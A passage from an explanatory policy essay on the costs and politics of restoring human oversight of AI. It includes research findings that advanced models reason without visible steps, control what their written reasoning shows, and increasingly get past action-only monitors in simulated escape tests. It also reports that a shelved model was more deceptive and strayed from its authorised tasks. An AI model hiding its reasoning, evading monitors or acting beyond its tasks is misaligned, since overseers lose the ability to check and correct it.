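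The opportunity to regain oversight could pass quickly. If the cost started at $10,000 and rose by 20 per cent a year, it would exceed $18,400 during the fourth year and reach $60,000 just before the end of the tenth. A government elected in year ten, unlike one elected in year two, could not expect to see the benefits before its next election.

The political problem is worse than the payback time suggests, because the household would see the $60,000 bill and the yearly charge for the checks but not the expected loss it avoids. At the 1 per cent yearly risk assumed earlier, there is an 88 per cent chance that no disaster would have happened in 13 years even without oversight. A government that paid for the repair would therefore probably be unable to point to a disaster it had prevented, and its opponents could call the repair a waste of money.

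Borrowing would spread the cost over more years. At 3 per cent interest, a loan of $60,000 costs $1,800 a year, well below the $4,600 gain, so the repair is still worth making. But avoiding a disaster doesn't give households money to pay the interest, so the government would have to raise it in taxes.

Voters sometimes accept projects whose main benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen. The Netherlands spent more than 40 years building the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers to prevent floods. It began after a storm in 1953 drowned more than 1,800 people. If AI followed this pattern, people might agree to pay for oversight only after a disaster, when restoring it would cost the most. By then they might also lack the expertise to restore it, whereas the Dutch in 1953 still had engineers who could build dams.

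### Whether the means of checking are holding

A law that restores oversight is useful only if inspectors can find out what AI systems are doing. One of the easiest ways is to read a model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and a person or another program can check these steps for signs of trouble.

Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. In another test, researchers told models to break out of simulated environments with deliberately weak defences. Newer models more often got past a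 monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning. Because the models were following instructions, the test measures their ability, not their inclination. The institute also concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. An inspector with a new legal right to read the tax system's records might find that they no longer explain its decisions.

Outside experts can still check some of what companies say. In a July 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, reviewed that claim in October and thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR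 is right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and after seeing them it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published report would have been too confident in the monitoring. Outside review worked in this case because METR had seen the unpublished material and could correct that impression. A reviewer that depends on a company's cooperation for such access could lose it, but a law could make the access permanent.

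Companies sometimes hold back a product when their own checks find a problem. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up at least some revenue and time by shelving it while its rivals kept working, which counts against the view that competition always overrides caution.

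The delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case is evidence of restraint by a company but little evidence of whether the public could have forced the same result. No hospital or tax agency relied on GPT-6.1 Astra yet. If OpenAI had found the same faults after a tax agency had used the model for ten years and dismissed its assessors, withdrawing it would have stopped the household's refund and perhaps its monthly payment.
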